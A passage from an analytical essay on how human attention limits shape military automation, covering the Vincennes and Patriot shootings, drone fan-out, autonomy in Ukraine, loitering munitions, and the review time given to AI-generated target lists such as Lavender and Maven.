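Unlike the problem in the calculation above, this was mostly a capacity limit. The crew had time to read an altitude, but the captain had to follow two fights at once, and the large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time. Better displays or a clearer division of work could have eased the problem. Crowe recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised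 psychological testing of Aegis operators as well as changes to the displays.

The deadline was also partly an estimate. According to the ship's intelligence, an F-14 would have to come within two miles to bomb it, and there was no record of F-14s doing so. At five or six miles a minute, the airliner would have taken about another minute and a half to get from ten miles to two. Rogers had reason not to wait that long, because he needed room to fire his missiles and could not be sure what the aircraft carried. The captain of the Sides, who had the same radar data, judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter and did not fire, but it was not heading for his ship.

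Whether Aegis would have done better alone depends on the rule it was given. A rule against shooting at climbing aircraft might have spared the airliner. But under the rule that the Vincennes announced at 06:51, to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, Aegis would have fired about two minutes earlier. Rogers hesitated at 20 miles. An automatic system would have removed that delay, which could have saved the passengers if the crew had used the time to check.

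### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing the three airmen aboard. These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign.

Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly and received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. The British inquiry, which Bode and Watts quote, found that the software's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat known to exist in Iraq. It also listed problems with the Tornado's identification equipment and with the Patriot crew's training. It said that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage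 early and to trust the Patriot system".

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, much longer than a person needs to press a button. Another minute would have helped only if they had known what to doubt. The US Defense Science Board noted that the friend-or-foe equipment had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how the second shooting grew out of an attempt to restore human control. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would have to take a second look before a missile could launch. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical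 director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so once a launcher was ready, it fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker locked on to the F-18.

The director may not have known that the batteries were in automatic mode, or may have forgotten it under pressure. In either case, nobody decided to shoot at an aircraft. The crew could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board later held that the director had enough evidence to do so. Hawley regards that as hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18.

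He traces both shootings to choices the Army made long before. An engineer told him that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's users could leave almost everything to the computer because little else flew that high and because they would accept large risks in a nuclear war. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where the same logic leads to more mistakes. In its guidance, the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode.

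In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to shoot at Iraqi Scud missiles, because a person cannot work through each step of a ballistic missile engagement in time. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, although a congressional report put the overall figure below 9 per cent. The Army was impressed with Patriot's performance, and then shortened its operators' training and used less experienced crews. In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about relying on automatic mode. After the shootings, an investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

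After the shootings, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often lands before such approval can be obtained. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles after that.

### A smaller job that is harder to do

In 2004 an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bode finds much the same problem across air defence, where the operator's role became smaller but more complex as machines took over more tasks. She identifies three difficulties. Operators who mostly watch lose track of the situation, because they have little to do until they suddenly have too much. They may not understand how the system reaches its output. And they often have only a couple of seconds to react.

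These difficulties make each other worse. An operator who understands the software could, for instance, recognise a known type of false track in a few seconds, while one who doesn't is more prone to automation bias. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode. He also doubts that training can solve the whole problem, since people are bad at watching for rare events over long periods.

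Hawley's experience with Patriot and earlier research on automation support that finding well. Bode's more ambitious claim, that such practice has lowered the standard of human control that states accept, rests partly on her earlier work with Watts, which drew on a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems and a study of accidents. No government announced the lower standard, and Bode says it was not intentional. US law, for example, requires an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force, but has never defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, developers and users treat a similar requirement for positive human control as met if there is "a warm body" at the console.

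The evidence suggests a lowered standard but has gaps. A catalogue of what weapons can do does not show how often crews use the automatic mode, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that the rules under which crews fire are mostly secret. Automatic firing did not cause all the accidents they study. Rogers turned a key himself, and the Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, killing 176 people, was probably firing manually at what it took for a cruise missile. That crew had about ten seconds to decide and could not reach its superiors.

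Governments also did not simply accept the results. The US Navy changed the Aegis displays, and the Air Force restricted Patriot so tightly that it could hardly serve its purpose. Bode and Watts could reply that these were repairs, and that neither service asked whether operators should have such a role at all. Even so, a state can accept six seconds of supervision for a gun that shoots at missiles without accepting it for a drone that hunts people. The more worrying question is whether the standard spreads from one to the other, and a study of air defence alone cannot settle it.

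### When delegation is easiest to defend

Defenders of automatic missile defence can reply that it mostly targets objects rather than people, that it protects a limited area around a ship or base, and that without it the ship may sink with everyone aboard. This is a good reply. If Phalanx shoots at an incoming missile and misses, the crew is no worse off than if it had not fired. A person who insisted on approving the shot could get the crew killed without protecting anyone.

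Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together. He warns that operators who distrust the machine too much can interfere with it. But he wants users to assume that the system makes mistakes, and to build trust by learning from experience when it works. He also wants crews to train on difficult cases instead of rote drills, and developers to test with skilled operators early enough to change the design. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootings to support a theory that traces military accidents to flaws in software development and acquisition.

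Together, the calculation and the accidents suggest that delegation is easiest to defend under these conditions:

1. The enemy's weapon sets the deadline, and earlier detection cannot extend it enough for a person to decide.
2. The machine can recognise the target from things it measures well, such as speed and course, and few harmless objects look similar.
3. The weapon covers a small area that people have checked for friendly and civilian traffic, and the crew switches on automatic mode only while the threat lasts.
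4. Holding fire would probably cost lives.
5. The crew knows how the system fails and which mode it is in, and has practised taking over.

A Phalanx gun firing at a fast missile in the open ocean can meet all the conditions. The Patriot batteries of 2003 faced a deadline when a real missile came, but they operated among friendly aircraft, with software that mistook aircraft for missiles and crews who had learned to trust it. The Vincennes did not meet even the first condition, because someone had time to check the aircraft's altitude.

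The conditions apply to each use of a weapon, so a system that meets them against one target may fail them against another. Phalanx can also engage small boats, which usually have people in them. A boat travelling at 30 knots takes more than two minutes to cover two kilometres, so the speed of missiles would not justify leaving the gun in automatic mode against boats.

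## Drones: one operator, many machines

A crew under missile attack runs out of time, but someone in charge of twenty drones is more likely to run out of attention, because several drones may need a decision at once, even if each decision is easy. Robotics researchers have a formula for this limit, and it shows which part of an operator's work uses the most capacity.

### How many drones one person can supervise

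Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, apply it to drones:

number of vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand a vehicle's problem, solve it and send the command.

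Suppose a drone can fly by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of an operator's attention. During those 60 seconds, the operator can attend to four other drones (60 / 15 = 4), so one person can handle five. If the operator also has to check a target each time, and this raises the interaction time to 45 seconds, one person can handle only about two drones (60 / 45 + 1 ≈ 2.3). Checking targets then takes up most of the operator's time, so anyone who wants bigger swarms will be tempted to drop the check.

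Cummings and Mitchell also account for the time a drone spends waiting because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add this waiting time to the interaction time, so an average wait of 15 seconds would cut the first example from five drones to three.

Researchers tested a model of operator capacity in a simulation where one person supervised four highly autonomous aircraft on a mission against air defences, changing their routes when necessary and ordering them to arm and fire. Once the model included the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator, the predicted number of aircraft one person could control fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of what was going on. It fell by 36 per cent even in a highly automated version where people intervened only in exceptional cases. This is a problem for plans to put one person "on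 the loop" of a large swarm, because that person's main job is to notice when something is wrong.

More recent work suggests that real teams do worse than the formula predicts. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the two most common versions of the formula overestimate fan-out. They distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The worse the operator's estimate, the fewer robots the operator can handle. However, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* concludes that the maximum team size always equals or exceeds the usual fan-out estimate. This result comes from mathematics and simulation, so it better shows what good scheduling could achieve than how tired operators perform.

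Fan-out, even if estimated perfectly, does not measure the quality of the decisions. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach its goal quickly while heading into a dead end. Similarly, a drone flying smoothly towards the wrong truck would seem to need no attention. The formula also assumes that the vehicles are identical and that the operator can work without a pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the first example, five drones keep the operator busy all the time, and staying below 70 per cent would mean supervising only three.

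### A hundred drones at once

US officers have used this limit to question whether a person can approve every shot against a swarm. In January 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a human might have to make the first decision but that he wasn't sure any human could keep up after that, according to Warrior Maven's *autonomous weapons may fire without humans but only on defense*. Pelini, a Pentagon official working on defences against drones, had a similar concern. He wanted a system that either gives the operator firing solutions as fast as possible or can "operate within a set of parameters", according to ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021). He added that this was a policy question.

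Murray went into more detail on 22 April 2021, at a conference on the law of future war. The defence news site Breaking Defense reported that he imagined a hundred or more drones flying in low and jamming American sensors. He asked whether a person could work out which to engage first and then "make 100 individual engagement decisions". He also asked whether a human was even necessary when the target was an unmanned platform.

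Unlike the question about a hundred decisions, the question about unmanned targets does not concern human limits. If nobody needs to approve destroying a machine, that is true of one slow drone as well as a hundred fast ones. Murray did insist on human involvement in any decision to use lethal force against a person, so his remarks support automatic fire at drones but not drones that choose which people to kill.

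The defenders in his example may not need to make a hundred decisions. Suppose the swarm is 5 kilometres away and flies at 50 metres per second, so it arrives in 100 seconds. An officer who spends five seconds on each drone would need 500 seconds. Five officers could just about manage if they could divide the swarm between them without confusion. But if all hundred drones are coming from enemy territory and no friendly ones are in the air, a single officer can decide once to shoot them all down and let software work out the firing order.

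Murray said that during the Cold War the Army considered young tank gunners ready for battle if they could tell friendly from enemy equipment 80 per cent of the time, while algorithms in current experiments reached about 98.8 per cent. That is a big improvement, but its value depends on what the algorithm is classifying. An error rate of 1.2 per cent means about one mistake in a swarm of a hundred enemy drones, and about 120 on a road used by 10,000 civilian vehicles. Murray wanted the algorithm only to recommend and the soldier to pull the trigger. AUSA's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority* (2021) reports that he left the rules to lawmakers and said that "now is the time to have that debate".

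### What autonomy does in Ukraine

*Defining Autonomy*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. In a swarm, one person controls many drones, but in Ukraine it typically takes three to six people to hit a target with one first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. Besides the pilot, an operator watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack. An army could automate much of the other work and still leave that decision to the commander.

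Much of the autonomy on these drones is there because of jamming. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, described "last-mile autonomy" to Schneider. If jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, software on the drone can continue to the target, perhaps using a library of targets it is allowed to hit. When the pilot has already picked out a particular vehicle, the software only finishes the attack, but the pilot can no longer call it off. At 25 metres per second, the last kilometre takes 40 seconds, long enough for a civilian car to pull up alongside. If the software has to find a vehicle by itself, it also chooses the target.

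In most accounts from 2026, people still do most of the flying. Valle reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) that pilots fly by hand while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. The Ukrainian news agency УНН finds in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator. Steckler judges in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that drone autonomy still needs significant pilot involvement.

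Ukraine also has an answer to jamming that involves no autonomy. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal. These drones make up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). The cables can be cut, as Horowitz points out, and they don't let a pilot fly more drones. But they let the pilot keep control all the way to the target, which weakens the claim that jamming leaves armies no choice but autonomy.

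Interception is more of a time problem. In December 2026 Ukraine reported that an AI-guided interceptor had hit a jet-powered Russian Geran-5 drone head-on. Interceptors normally chase their targets and strike from behind (Laichter, 2026, *AI-guided drone takes down Geran-5 head-on, Ukraine says*). Suppose the target flies at 130 metres per second and the interceptor at 90. The interceptor can't catch it from behind, and in a head-on approach they close at 220 metres per second. A pilot who first sees the target at 500 metres has a little over two seconds to steer. The machine needs to steer, but a person may have had several minutes to decide that the Geran was a target.

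Some pilots already control several cargo drones at once, the case that fan-out describes. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with a click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a month. If each drone flew by itself for 20 minutes and needed four minutes of manual control, the fan-out formula would allow six per operator. Launching them one by one helps keep those four-minute periods from overlapping. A strike drone could fly to its target area in the same way, with a person taking over for the attack.

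### The drones over Kyiv

Some of Russia's Geran drones compare the ground with stored images, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). This helps establish a drone's position but doesn't necessarily involve choosing a target.

It is less clear whether anyone has fielded fully autonomous drones. CSIS wrote in 2026 that nobody had, and that Russia's V2U came closest. Yet in the same paper it warned that Russia was "already fielding fully autonomous systems". In December, Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. These designs use cheap parts, such as a small computer that costs about $100.

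On 2 December 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said jamming had forced Russian drones to select targets with their on-board systems. Skuratov's *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which Beskrestnov described two programs, a standard one in which a jammed drone keeps searching for a target as long as it has fuel, and another in which it strikes anywhere.

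Beskrestnov speaks for one side in the war, and it is hard to tell from the damage whether software or a Russian officer chose a particular building. The analyst Rob Lee sees the more frequent strikes on central Kyiv as a change in Russian tactics and a greater willingness to take risks. That could explain some of the damage even if the software did not fail.

Human capacity explains very little here. Kryzhanivska cites an estimate that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. That is around four per hour of December daylight, which a small team could supervise if the links held. A drone that lost its link wouldn't have to attack, because engineers could program it to disarm itself. Russia's programmers evidently prefer a random hit to a wasted drone, which is a very poor reason to let a machine choose targets in a city full of civilians.

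A simple way to tell the reasons apart is to ask what would remove the need for autonomy:

| Use | Would an unjammable link be enough? | Would more operators be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Final guidance after jamming | Yes | No |
| Steering an interceptor head-on | No | No |
| Flying a group of cargo drones | No | Yes |
| Choosing targets over Kyiv after jamming | Yes, with a few operators | No |

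### Loitering munitions and the Kargu-2

A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area, looks for a target and destroys itself by hitting it. At least 15 militaries have them, according to Bode. The anti-personnel models she and Tom Watts examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours, with ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A 50-kilometre radius covers about 7,850 square kilometres, and the situation on the ground can change completely in six hours, so whoever launches one may know very little about what it will find.

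Most manufacturers describe these weapons as having a human in or on the loop, but Bode finds that many seem to have a built-in ability to attack without human approval. She expects armies with this ability will eventually use it, and jamming gives them an obvious reason to.

Horowitz is less worried, because militaries have accepted something similar since the 1980s. A pilot can fire a missile that homes in on radar signals, and nobody controls it after launch, even if the radar turns out to be on a hospital roof. But the pilot in his example believes that a particular radar is there, whereas a munition that searches for hours for anything resembling a tank leaves much more to its software.

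Human limits are a weak justification for letting munitions strike without human approval. Suppose each munition searches for 30 minutes before finding a possible target, and an officer needs two minutes to check it. One officer could then handle 16 munitions and still approve every strike. Several finds at once would cause a queue, but a munition with hours of fuel can usually wait. The risk of losing the communications link is a better argument, since an officer can't check a target without receiving its image.

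The best-known case is disputed. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, against militias in March 2020. The panel classed it as a lethal autonomous weapon and said it had attacked without human supervision. STM replied that an operator carries out every mission in full, with a person in the loop. But Bode points out that STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep learning, and that there had been talk of adding facial recognition.

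The advertising makes STM's denial about the Kargu-2's capabilities less convincing, but it doesn't prove that anyone used the autonomous mode in Libya. A strike in either mode could look the same from the ground, so the evidence would have to come from the drone's data or the people who launched it. Without either, the case is a poor basis for claiming that autonomous weapons have already attacked people, or that they haven't.

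### Ways to keep people choosing the targets

The most direct alternative to delegating the choice of target is to give each person fewer drones. At 45 seconds per check, twenty drones would need about ten operators. That is more than one person commanding a swarm, but far fewer than the 60 to 120 people that twenty simultaneous first-person-view strikes would take now. Even with engineers and commanders added, an army could save a lot of labour and still have a person check every target.

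Better software can reduce the work further. *GURU* (2026) describes two programmes of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In one, a single commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications. The other considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. *GURU* aims to have people set goals and limits, handle exceptions and authorise actions instead of piloting. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator writes one sentence asking drones to check some houses for fire, and gets back locations and camera images. This shortens the instructions, but someone would still have to look at the images. Its developers tested it with up to five drones but without human operators, so the tests don't show how much attention it would save.

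Approval by group or area saves more time, because one decision covers many attacks. It works well when the targets are alike and someone has checked the area, as with an incoming swarm over an empty field. It is a poor fit for a column of vehicles that may include an ambulance, because the person approving the column has not judged each vehicle. A commander can reduce the risk by limiting attacks to, for example, one square kilometre and ten minutes, but it is harder to settle who is responsible for a mistake made under an order given in advance.

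Limiting weapons to certain types of target is attractive because, as Murray said, destroying a drone usually kills nobody. But Ukraine's defence ministry says drones already evacuate wounded soldiers from positions the enemy has cut off. A weapon permitted to shoot down any unmanned aircraft could kill a wounded soldier, so the rule would have to exclude evacuation drones and the weapon would have to recognise them.

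None of these alternatives works when a drone without a cable loses its link and then has only one chance to find a moving target. An army that insists on human approval will sometimes lose such a target. In an attack on people, that is usually acceptable, because the drone can abort the attack and the army can send another one.

CSIS argues that software that assigns targets to many drones should count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage those targets without further human intervention. Having a pilot for every drone would offer little protection if the software had already selected each drone's target.

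## AI-generated target lists: more targets than people can check

Armies use software such as Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the US Maven Smart System to propose targets for strikes. These are decision-support systems, so people still approve each target and formally make the decision. But when the software proposes more targets than the staff can examine, they may only glance at its output before approving a target, which in practice leaves the decision to the software.

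Militaries want such software partly because better sensors and weapons give them much more information to process (Georgia Tech, 2026).

### From data to an approved strike

A typical system works in roughly this order:

1. It gathers data, such as satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intercepted communications.
2. Software searches the data for matches to a profile. It may recognise a rocket launcher in an image, or score people by how closely their behaviour resembles that of known fighters.
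3. The software ranks the matches and lists those above a chosen score.
4. Analysts review the list and estimate how many civilians a strike might kill.
5. The software suggests a weapon or aircraft for each target.
6. A commander approves the strike, and the staff watch the result.

Maven covers most of this sequence. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user who has selected an aircraft or other weapon can order the strike and monitor its effects in the same system.

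The people who choose the cut-off score in step 3 partly decide how long the list is. Suppose the software scores 10,000 people and 200 of them score above 90. Lowering the cut-off to 70 might produce a list of 2,000. The software is less sure about the 1,800 extra names, so they need more checking, but the longer list leaves analysts less time for each name.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and facilities to bomb, and Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. The Conversation describes reports of a third system, "Where's Daddy?", which alerts the military when someone Lavender has marked returns home, often to their family.

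A former chief of staff of the Israeli military said that one system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously, Tech Brew reports. At that 730-fold increase, a staff of the same size would have 730 times less time for each target, even if no one ordered less careful checks. A team that could once spend 100 hours on a target would have about eight minutes.

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects with little human oversight. One anonymous intelligence officer said they normally spent about 20 seconds checking each of Lavender's targets before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male. Anonymous sources also said officers did this even though they knew that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong.

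A reviewer who checks only that a target is male can remove women whom the software marked by mistake, but will miss men who aren't fighters and only behave like them. If a tenth of the names on a list of 30,000 are wrong, the army has no reason to attack 3,000 of the people on it, and every man among them would pass the check.

The Israeli military disputes this account. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says that the data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, the military denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently.

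The two accounts conflict about what Lavender is, but less about the checks, because a directive can require an independent examination and an officer can still spend only 20 seconds on it. Records of when officers opened and approved each file would be better evidence than either account. Many later publications repeat the 20-second figure, including Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), but they rely on Abraham's reporting and do not independently confirm it. The figure also does not cover every check before a strike, since the army separately considered how many civilians an attack might kill.

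### What a longer check would cost

If an army reviews 100 targets a day, the reviews take about 33 minutes of human attention at 20 seconds each, and 100 hours at one hour each.

| Time per target | Attention for 100 targets | Analysts needed, at ten hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 1, for a small part of the day |
| 10 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes | 2 |
| 1 hour | 100 hours | 10 |
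| 4 hours | 400 hours | 40 |

The shortage of capacity therefore results partly from the army's choices about pace and staffing. An army with one analyst could allow an hour per target by adding nine more analysts, or by reviewing only ten targets a day and letting the others wait. Ten analysts are a small expense for an army that drops 100 bombs a day.

The calculation leaves out some difficulties. Analysts who know the language and the area take a long time to train, and even they may miss a mistake in bad data after an hour of review. Information also goes out of date, so a target reviewed carefully on Monday needs another look before a strike on Thursday.

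If a mobile launcher is about to fire rockets at a town, the army has to act immediately. A junior fighter at home with his family creates no such deadline, yet an officer quoted in Abraham's investigation said that the army bombed such fighters at home "as a first option" because it was easier.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls that in Iraq and Afghanistan "scaling operations meant scaling people". He presents Maven as a way to expand operations without adding analysts at the same rate.

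How much AI reduces the number of people needed is less certain. Tech Brew reports that identifying targets took 2,000 intelligence analysts during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and that AI "apparently" helped reduce this to about 20 in Iran, but it does not attribute the comparison to a named official. The figures also don't measure the quality of the work. The smaller staff may be doing the same work with better tools, or leaving some of it undone.

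The US-led air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn Pentagon declaration that Maven workflows helped direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The Pentagon filed the declaration in a lawsuit over Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok had contributed to those workflows. Just Security also cites reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven.

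Official figures on speed are harder to interpret. Stanley says that the systems compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours. These figures must describe different parts of the process, and neither measures how long a person spent checking a target. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that users went through 20 billion tokens (fragments of text that a language model processes) a day. That shows heavy use, but staff could have used them for anything from choosing targets to summarising reports.

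The 13,000 targets in the 38-day air war average about 342 a day. Spending an hour checking each one would have taken about 35 analysts working ten-hour shifts. Maven has more than 50,000 users, so the US military could surely have found 35 people, even if few of those users are trained in targeting. The first day would have required 100 analysts, but the United States knew when it planned to attack and could have checked many targets beforehand.

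Many of the targets also did not need to be struck immediately. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists 1,450 industrial targets among the 13,000, along with more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. An air-defence unit may move or shoot down an aircraft within minutes, whereas a factory will usually still be there a week later. Even so, a commander may want to destroy the factory before it delivers more weapons.

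Outsiders know little about what people did between the software's output and the strike. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the military used AI to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages. But Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear exactly how Maven was used. Congress also had trouble finding out, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS he was confident that a human was in the loop, which may well be true but does not establish how much time that person had to check the targets.

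After a US strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it, Common Dreams reports. By July, officials had not publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and Just Security cited reports that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If those reports are right, the military needed someone to stop and deal with the warnings, not software that found targets faster.

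### The "need" for speed

Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, two scholars of international law, question whether armies need to select targets this fast. Militaries usually argue that the side that completes its decision loop first will win. In *The 'Need' for Speed* (2024), Bo and Dorsey cite critics who say that this model suits particular tactical settings, such as combat between aircraft, but transfers badly to fighting in a city. A fighter pilot who hesitates may be shot down within seconds, but an officer choosing which apartment block to bomb often has time to wait, and may learn by waiting that the building is full of families.

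They recommend "tactical patience", which means using available time to see more, understand more and develop more options. They also argue that a longer list makes more strikes likely, because people tend to prefer action even when doing nothing would be better. This tendency may well matter in a targeting cell, but incentives could have the same effect. An Israeli source quoted in their article said that officers were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Officers judged this way have a reason to approve targets even if they have no natural preference for action.

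The legal part of Bo and Dorsey's critique concerns the duty to take feasible precautions. They argue that speed, volume and complexity can make human judgement impossible or meaningless even when a person formally approves each target. Automation bias makes this worse. Their account of Gaza depends heavily on anonymous testimony, but their general argument would hold even if every detail about Lavender were wrong, because anyone who has to approve hundreds of complicated recommendations in a day will examine most of them superficially.

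A reported accuracy of 90 per cent can mean that 90 per cent of the people or objects on a target list are legitimate targets, so one in ten is not. It can also mean that the software classifies 90 per cent of the whole population correctly, in which case the share of errors on the list can be much higher. Suppose a city has 20,000 fighters and 980,000 civilians, and the software is right about 90 per cent of each group. It would list 18,000 fighters and 98,000 civilians, so more than four in five names would be wrong. An officer who is told only that the software is "90 per cent accurate" can't tell how much checking the list needs.

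### Human capacity as a ceiling

In a June 2026 briefing for talks on military AI at the United Nations in Geneva, Human Rights Watch called for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states adopt safeguards. One of these is meaningful human control over the speed and scale of military systems, so that both stay "within the cognitive capacities of users".

This demand starts from the same human limit as the argument for delegation. But Human Rights Watch would cap the number of targets at what the available people can check, whereas supporters of delegation would accept the number and let the machine do whatever people can't. Under the cap, a unit that wants to approve more targets has to add analysts or make the check quicker without making it worse.

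Human Rights Watch also rejects lack of time as an excuse. It accepts that circumstances, including military ones, affect which precautions are feasible, but argues that an army cannot create the time pressure itself and then use it to justify skipping them. This argument is strong when the attack could have waited a day, as with a factory, but weaker when an enemy launcher is about to fire.

One practical weakness of the ceiling is that Human Rights Watch does not specify how long a proper check takes. An army could declare that 20 seconds is enough and claim to be well within its officers' capacity. No single minimum time would suit both a tank in an open field and an apartment block, but each military could set minimums for different kinds of target and record whether its staff kept to them.

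A government may also object that an enemy will not keep to the same limit. Hegseth told senators that the United States had to "stay ahead" and named targeting cycles among the things that AI improves (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Falling behind could be dangerous in a war against an equal, but that risk is a poor justification for the pace of targeting in Gaza or Iran, where the side with the targeting software also had far greater air power.

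### Whether faster analysis can spare civilians

The best argument for these systems is that they may prevent mistakes. Human reviewers with poor information kill civilians even when they work slowly, and an analyst sixteen hours into a shift will miss things. Stanley says AI can sift large datasets faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone. Software could compare a target with a current list of schools and hospitals, flag that the newest photograph is several years old, or find children in drone video that nobody had time to watch.

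Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so these results are a poor guide to Maven's accuracy now. Recognition tests also leave out much of the problem, because software can correctly recognise a building but lack the information that its owners turned it into a school.

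Whether civilians benefit depends on what the army does with the time it saves. Suppose ten analysts work ten hours a day and software cuts the work on each target from five hours to one. They can keep processing 20 targets a day and spend four extra hours checking each one, or they can process 100 targets with no extra checking. The reported tenfold increase in Iran suggests that the United States used much of the time saved to attack more targets.

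Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the Trump administration sought to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered the Pentagon to create. Just Security reports that the administration also significantly cut the resources for investigating civilian harm. Removing the people who protect civilians makes it hard to claim that AI frees people for that work.

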